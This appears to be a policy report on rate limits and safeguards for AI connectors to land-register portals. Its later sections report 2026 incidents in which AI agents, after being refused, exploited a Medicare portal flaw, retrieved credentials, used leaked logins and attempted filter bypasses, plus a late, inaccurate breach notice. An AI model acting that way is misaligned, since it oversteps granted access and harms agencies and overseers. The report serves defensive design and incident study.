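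Limits on each network address, like those in Poland's rules, would have helped if the January flood had come from 14 addresses. With the same token bucket for each address, the 14 together could have sent only 10,220 requests. But anyone could get around these limits, including Poland's, by renting more addresses, so the portal also needs a limit on the total number of public searches.

### What a connector does to the count

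A connector's users all share its address and possibly its account. If 500 people use a land assistant in the same hour and each needs four requests, the connector sends 2,000 requests that hour, or about 33 a minute. A limit of six a minute, reasonable for a household, would block more than four-fifths of them. The English limit on owners' names has the same effect if the connector uses a single account, because all its users would share six names a minute.

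Typing speed also no longer limits the number of requests. A model with a tool for looking up single parcels may need 600 calls to answer "Does anyone in this village have a bank loan?" When a model searches for many spellings of one name, a portal's bot detection could confuse them with random keywords like those used in Karnataka.

Different limits are needed for each of these problems. The numbers below are for an invented portal that can handle 40 public searches a second:

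| What the limit applies to | Example | Who counts | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10 lookups, after which the user must agree to more | The connector | A model that tries parcel after parcel |
| One user | A bucket of 10 that refills at 6 a minute, and no more than 100 lookups a day | The portal if each user has a token, otherwise the connector | One person copying a village |
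| One connector | 10 a second | The portal | A faulty update, or one company using most of the capacity |
| All public searches | 40 a second | The portal | A flood from thousands of accounts |

Users can easily evade the per-conversation limit by starting a new conversation, so it mainly prevents accidental overuse. It has to count calls to the portal, because counting the user's messages would miss the 600 calls made to answer a single question. The connector's limit should also reserve some calls for each user, so that one person with a long list can't use them all.

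The limit on all searches protects the registration offices, provided their work has its own capacity, so that clerks can register a sale even when the public search is full. It does much less for people who want to search. If 86 malicious and 10 honest requests arrive each second and the portal accepts 40 at random, only 42 per cent of the honest ones get through. Taking one request from each account in turn is fairer, because someone with a single request doesn't have to wait while the portal handles a thousand from another account. An attacker with enough accounts can still crowd people out, so the limits on users and on new accounts are still necessary.

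### Repeated requests

A portal that starts to fail may get more traffic because of it, since programs and people try again. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, and a connector makes at most *n* attempts, the average number of attempts per lookup is

(1 − *pⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

With up to four attempts, a failure rate of 50 per cent nearly doubles the traffic, to 1.9 requests per lookup. At 90 per cent the average is 3.4. (The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, which is optimistic for an overloaded server.)

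With a language model, retries can happen at several levels. If the connector makes four attempts and then returns an error, the model may call the tool again, as MCP encourages after an input error. Three such calls produce 12 requests. If the user asks again and the same retries follow, the total for one parcel is 24.

Only one part of the system should therefore retry, and the connector is the best choice because it can read the portal's headers and time the waits. It should wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and never less than the time in the `Retry-After` header. Each wait should include a random extra delay so that a thousand connectors that received an error at the same moment don't all retry together.

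After the last attempt, the connector should return a result that the model can pass on to the user, such as "The land register is busy. No search is possible before 10:45." It should also block further calls until then. With only a "request failed" error, the model may change the survey number and try again, which adds traffic and may return the wrong parcel.

Automatic retries are suitable for searches, but a repeated purchase or application must carry its original message ID.

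When most requests are failing, even careful retries add to the load on the portal. A cut-off, called a circuit breaker, temporarily stops all requests. For example, if more than half of the requests in the last 30 seconds have failed, the connector sends nothing for a minute. It then tries a single request and resumes slowly if that works. The portal's operator should have a separate switch for blocking an individual connector, since a faulty one may not stop by itself.

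### Reusing recent answers

Caching, or keeping an answer in case someone needs it again, reduces traffic without refusing anyone. Within a conversation, the connector can keep the record of 112/3 so that a follow-up question about the owner doesn't need another search. It can keep the list of village codes for days. If a search shows that a parcel does not exist, the connector can keep that result for a few minutes in case the model repeats the search.

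How long the connector can cache an answer depends on what someone might do with it. A village's name rarely changes, but the charges on a parcel can change within hours. A cached search for charges should show when it was run, just as an answer from a nightly copy of the register should show the copy's time, and the user should be able to request a new search. The connector should skip the cache for a final check before payment.

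A cache can also bypass the portal's access rules. If a clerk's search stores a restricted record in a shared cache, the connector may give that record to a citizen without querying the portal. The connector should share only public fields between users and cache everything else separately for each user.

Caching would have done little against the January flood, because a stored answer helps only when someone repeats a search. Random keywords rarely repeat.

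### Banks, bailiffs and lawyers

A large number of requests doesn't by itself indicate abuse. Estonia's land register answered about 1.06 million requests a day between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Nortal. Kaveri received more than half that number in two hours during the flood. Estonia's traffic averages about 12 requests a second over 24 hours, one-seventh of the rate in Karnataka. Its peaks are higher because most requests come in the morning and afternoon. If all the requests came within ten hours, the rate would be about 29 a second.

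Nearly 40 per cent of the Estonian requests come from the Chamber of Bailiffs and Trustees, which sends about 419,000 a day to find property that bailiffs can seize for unpaid debts. The Land Board, which compares the register with the map of parcels, sends about 205,000. The chamber averages 291 requests a minute over the whole day, almost twice the default limit for a business unit on HM Land Registry's two faster services. The comparison is rough, because the chamber acts for a whole profession and the services are different. But a limit based on how house buyers search would stop the bailiffs' work within seconds.

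A bank checking 50,000 mortgages would need almost six days at six requests a minute, but less than six hours at 150. If the registry offers no legal way to make this many searches, the bank may spread them over many employees' accounts or buy the data from a company that has copied the register, and either would leave the registry with less control than a higher limit would.

The usual remedy is an agreed quota. HM Land Registry invites customers worried about a limit to contact it about an increase. A bank's agreement could name the computers that will connect, the purpose, the daily volume and a person to call if something goes wrong. It could also move large checks to the night, when an Estonian-style register has capacity to spare. Each organization should have its own quota, so that a bank's faulty program uses up the bank's allowance and doesn't slow the public's searches.

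Some of this traffic may be unnecessary. A bank that checks every mortgage each month mostly learns that nothing has changed. If the registry notified the bank whenever someone registered a change on one of those properties, the bank could make far fewer requests and would learn of problems sooner.

Quotas favour organizations large enough to negotiate. A lawyer who works alone may need 300 lookups in one week for an inheritance case and none for the rest of the year. A temporary increase, which the lawyer could request online with a case number, would suit this better than a yearly contract. Journalists are harder to accommodate, because they may not want to tell a government office what they are investigating. A daily limit somewhat above what most people need would let them work slowly without asking permission, but it would also let a patient person copy records in bulk.

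A company that runs a land assistant for the public also needs a large quota, but the registry can learn little from the number of users about what each of them is doing. The registry could grant the quota on condition that there are limits for each user and each conversation, and that the company identifies a user when the registry reports a problem. The registry should also start with a small quota, because a new version of a model may suddenly make five calls where the old one made two, whereas a bank can estimate how many mortgages it will check next month.

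## AI agents on government data sites in 2026: limits that do not depend on the model

In June 2026 an OpenAI model that was looking for health statistics broke into an Australian government server. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, and there is no sign that an outsider had deceived it. It was working as an agent, which means it chose each step of a multi-step task itself. Agents also behaved improperly on US and Canadian government sites that spring and summer, with less effect. None of the publicly named sites is a land register, so these incidents apply to land lookups only by analogy. They do show that a model that is refused access may look for another way in.

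### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, published spending totals on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, most of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

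The intrusion took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, where a flaw in the public reporting page let it run commands on the server without an account. It read source code, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, citing Reuters, reports that the model had tried other routes after being blocked repeatedly.

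Australian officials said the portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems for individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The harm was therefore small for such a deep intrusion. But the agent wrote to the server even though the task needed only published totals, so an agent asked only for data may still do more than read it.

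OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". In a less clear case, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey totals from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI says it is uncertain whether the agency meant the totals to be accessible. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* adds that a model researching wildfires worked out details of a New South Wales database that its operator had not meant to publish.

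### Incidents in the United States and Canada

OpenAI has acknowledged two incidents on US federal sites, neither of which it regards as a breach. In one, an agent found login details for a Census Bureau site exposed online and used them. OpenAI accepts that the agent should not have done this, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the information was publicly available anyway, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. In the other incident, agents copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and shared it on an online forum. OpenAI says these agents did not use the commission's credentials or change anything, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали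 сайт Минобразования США*.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's civil-rights data site on 17 June. They included a crude, failed attempt to bypass the database's filters. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests that OpenAI was involved but does not prove it. The company was still investigating in late September and does not seem to have published a result. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

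Nobody has established who ran the agents that visited Library and Archives Canada. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests from 28 May and 9 June related to records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen carried attacks, all of which apparently failed. The researchers saw similarities to activity they had attributed to OpenAI but were not confident enough to attribute these requests to it. Suspicious activity on sites of the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is also unattributed. In the US and Canadian data, the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining information that was not already public.

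### The Australian review

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. The government plans legislation in 2027. It also plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

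EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and set no rule or start date, although some headlines announced mandatory reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither police nor a court has tested that view.

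### A refused question about a parcel

Suppose a user asks a land assistant about a boundary dispute over survey number 112/3, but the portal allows only the parties to open the case file. A model with a web browser could look for the file elsewhere, use a login that someone left online, or send unusual values to the portal to see what it returns. Agents did something similar to each of these in 2026.

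Checking users would not help, because this user is honest and has asked a reasonable question. Filtering for hidden instructions would not help either, because the record contains none. The pressure seems to come from the task itself. The data on the Department of Education's site matched a question in a public test of web research, and Cable and colleagues infer that the agents' scores depended on finding obscure facts. A land assistant is not scored when it answers a citizen, but its model may have learned persistence from such tests.

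An instruction to respect refusals is worth including in the assistant's setup, but the operator can't rely on it because the model may not follow it. The limits below work whether or not the model follows the instruction.

### Restricting what the connector can reach

The operator can put the connector behind a network filter that allows connections only to listed addresses. A land lookup needs the portal's search interface and the login server, and probably nothing else. The filter should run outside the connector's own code so that a flaw in the connector cannot add addresses to the list. It should also check redirects, since a listed page may forward a request to an unlisted address.

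The list should exclude any service that fetches other websites on request, because a filter that allowed one would in effect allow most of the internet. The requests to the Department of Education and some of those to the Australian health institute went through an outside service of this kind.

A list of allowed addresses alone would not have protected the Medicare portal, because the flaw was in its public reporting page, which any connector for Medicare statistics would have needed on its list. The land-record connector therefore also has to build every request itself from a few checked values, so that the model cannot write the text that reaches the server. If those values are a village code from an official list and a survey number in a fixed format, they leave very little room for a command.

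After the incidents, OpenAI took the stricter step of blocking live internet access in the research environments involved, and it now supplies web pages from stored copies. Stored copies are suitable for training a model to find published statistics, but they would miss recent mortgages, so allowing access to a short list of live addresses is more practical for a land lookup.

These restrictions cover only requests that pass through the connector. If the chat application also has a web browser, the model can use it to open the portal's public pages after the connector has refused a request. A state that runs its own chatbot can leave the browser out, but a company that offers a connector for other people's applications cannot, because each user chooses which other tools to install.

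Without a browser, the model cannot look up explanations of legal terms or fees, which people asking about land often want. The state can provide a separate tool that returns stored copies of its official guidance. The model would choose a page by title and could not supply a web address.

### Credentials from elsewhere

In the Census incident, the agent found someone else's login and used it. Keeping the connector's own key out of the model's input, as recommended earlier for the English registry, would not have prevented this. A land tool should therefore have no field for a password, key or token. The connector should use only the credential from the user's login session or from its own protected storage. A model that finds a password on a web page or in a scanned deed then cannot send it to the portal through the tool.

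Portals can also give out credentials by design. The crime-mapping site of a New South Wales statistics bureau sends credentials to visitors' browsers so the map can load its data. When an OpenAI model used this public tool, the server also returned settings, logs and details of internal jobs. A land portal with a public parcel map may work the same way. Its operator should assume that anyone can read a key sent to a browser, and should limit that key to what an anonymous visitor may see.

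### Treating a refusal as final

MCP encourages a model to correct a call after an error, which is useful for a misspelled village but risky after a refusal. The connector has to distinguish between them, because the model may treat both as obstacles. A land connector could use these rules:

| The portal's reply | What the connector does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| A value has the wrong format | Allows a corrected call | The name of the faulty value |
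| The parcel does not exist | Waits for the user to check the village and number | A request to ask the user |
| The portal is busy | Blocks calls until the portal's stated time | The time when searching can resume |
| The login has expired | Suspends the tool until the user logs in again | A notice that the user has to log in |
| The user may not see the record | Blocks further requests for that record | The refusal and the land office's contact details |
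| Anything the connector does not recognize | Stops and alerts an engineer | A notice that the search failed |

The connector must store each refusal itself and block further requests for that record. It should save the record's number in a standard form, so that 112/3 and 112/03 count as the same parcel, and apply the block to every tool that could return the record. It should attach the block to the user's token, so that starting a new conversation does not remove it, and keep it in place for perhaps a day.

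A portal's refusals can be hard to recognize. Some portals return "not found" for a restricted record to avoid revealing that it exists, and others return an ordinary page with "access denied" somewhere in the text. A developer has to test each portal with a restricted record before writing rules for handling refusals.

Final refusals will sometimes stop people who have a right to the record. For example, a daughter who has inherited a plot may not yet be registered as its owner. More attempts by the model would not establish her right. She needs a person who can examine her documents, so the reply should include the office to contact and a reference number for the refused request.

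The application should also display the refusal itself beside the model's answer. Otherwise, a model that couldn't access the charges on a plot may report that there are none.

### Alerts and the stop switch

Counting refusals can catch activity that a request limit would miss. A busy archive might not notice the 899 requests that Library and Archives Canada received on two days. But 13 of them carried attacks, and even one database command in a field meant for a name or number is a reason to investigate. The 200,000 requests to the Department of Education in one day would stand out by volume alone.

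An operator could end a conversation after three refusals and alert an engineer after twenty refusals from the same connector within ten minutes. These numbers are a starting point, to adjust after a few weeks of normal use. The operator should count mistyped survey numbers separately, because they are common and staff would soon ignore alerts that included them. A value that contains a command should trigger an alert the first time.

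The Medicare intrusion happened between about four and five in the morning. An alert that waited for office hours would have come too late, and even an engineer on call may need half an hour to understand the problem. Software should therefore suspend the connector first and then call someone. By OpenAI's own assessment, its present monitoring would have detected the June activity and called staff for urgent review.

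The stop switch should close the connector's network route and cancel its tokens, because a message telling the model to stop works only if the model complies. The switch also has to cancel queued calls and stop every running copy of the connector, since one service may run dozens. The portal needs its own switch, as described for Kaveri, in case the connector's operator does not respond.

Staff should be able to use either switch without a manager's approval. A false alarm does little harm to users of a lookup service, who lose some answers for an hour and can search the portal themselves. Stopping a service that files applications is harder, because someone may have paid a fee for a form the service has not yet sent.

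### Whom to tell, and how soon

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

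The first notice also wrongly said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. The company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email might have left its passwords unchanged.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He said it had learned that sharing partial information early is better. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

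A company that connects a model to a land portal can agree with the registry in advance on how to report security incidents. The agreement should name a security contact on each side, with a telephone number that someone answers at night, and both sides should test the number. It could require a first notice, marked as provisional, within 24 hours of a suspected incident. The notice should give the times, the account and the network addresses involved, so that the registry can search its own logs instead of relying on the company's description.

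An agency needs to still have those logs when a notice arrives. The email reached Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion, so an agency that deleted its logs after a month would have had little left to check. The six-month retention period that Poland's attorneys propose for records of who read the data would have been long enough in this case.

Agents may also come from companies that have no agreement with the registry. The portal should publish a security contact address for these companies and have someone check it more than once a day.

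### How much less room a fixed tool has

There are good reasons to doubt that these incidents predict how agents will behave in land lookups. They involved general research agents with access to the open internet, and at least one was an experimental model under test. Such behaviour also seems rare. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organizations. More cases may emerge, but most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research.

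A connector that accepts only a village code and a survey number removes the most serious of these risks, if the model has no browser or other network tool. The model then cannot search for leaked passwords, run commands on the registry's server or move on to another agency's site after a refusal. A sequence of events like the one in Australia would first require a flaw in the connector.

The model can still look up the wrong parcel, and it can still make many permitted requests in a row, which rate limits should address. The operator may also weaken the safeguards later by adding a tool that opens web pages or sends free text to the portal, so each new tool needs the same review as the first, even if it is read-only.

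A well-designed connector cannot restrict agents that don't use it. Other people's assistants can visit a land portal's public pages, as OpenAI's agents visited the Medicare site, and the portal has to withstand them without help from their developers. Kwon advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites soon after a model from Kwon's company broke into one. The advice serves the company's interests, but it is correct, because someone could deliberately use an agent to do what this one did by accident.

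Publishing data in a more suitable form can reduce these visits. 24-ore reports that Australia has permanently switched off the Medicare portal and is moving its public statistics to the government's open-data site. A registry could publish a file of the number of sales and mortgages in each village, so that an agent with a statistical question has no reason to query the register. Publishing owners' names this way would create the bulk copy that the registry wants to prevent.
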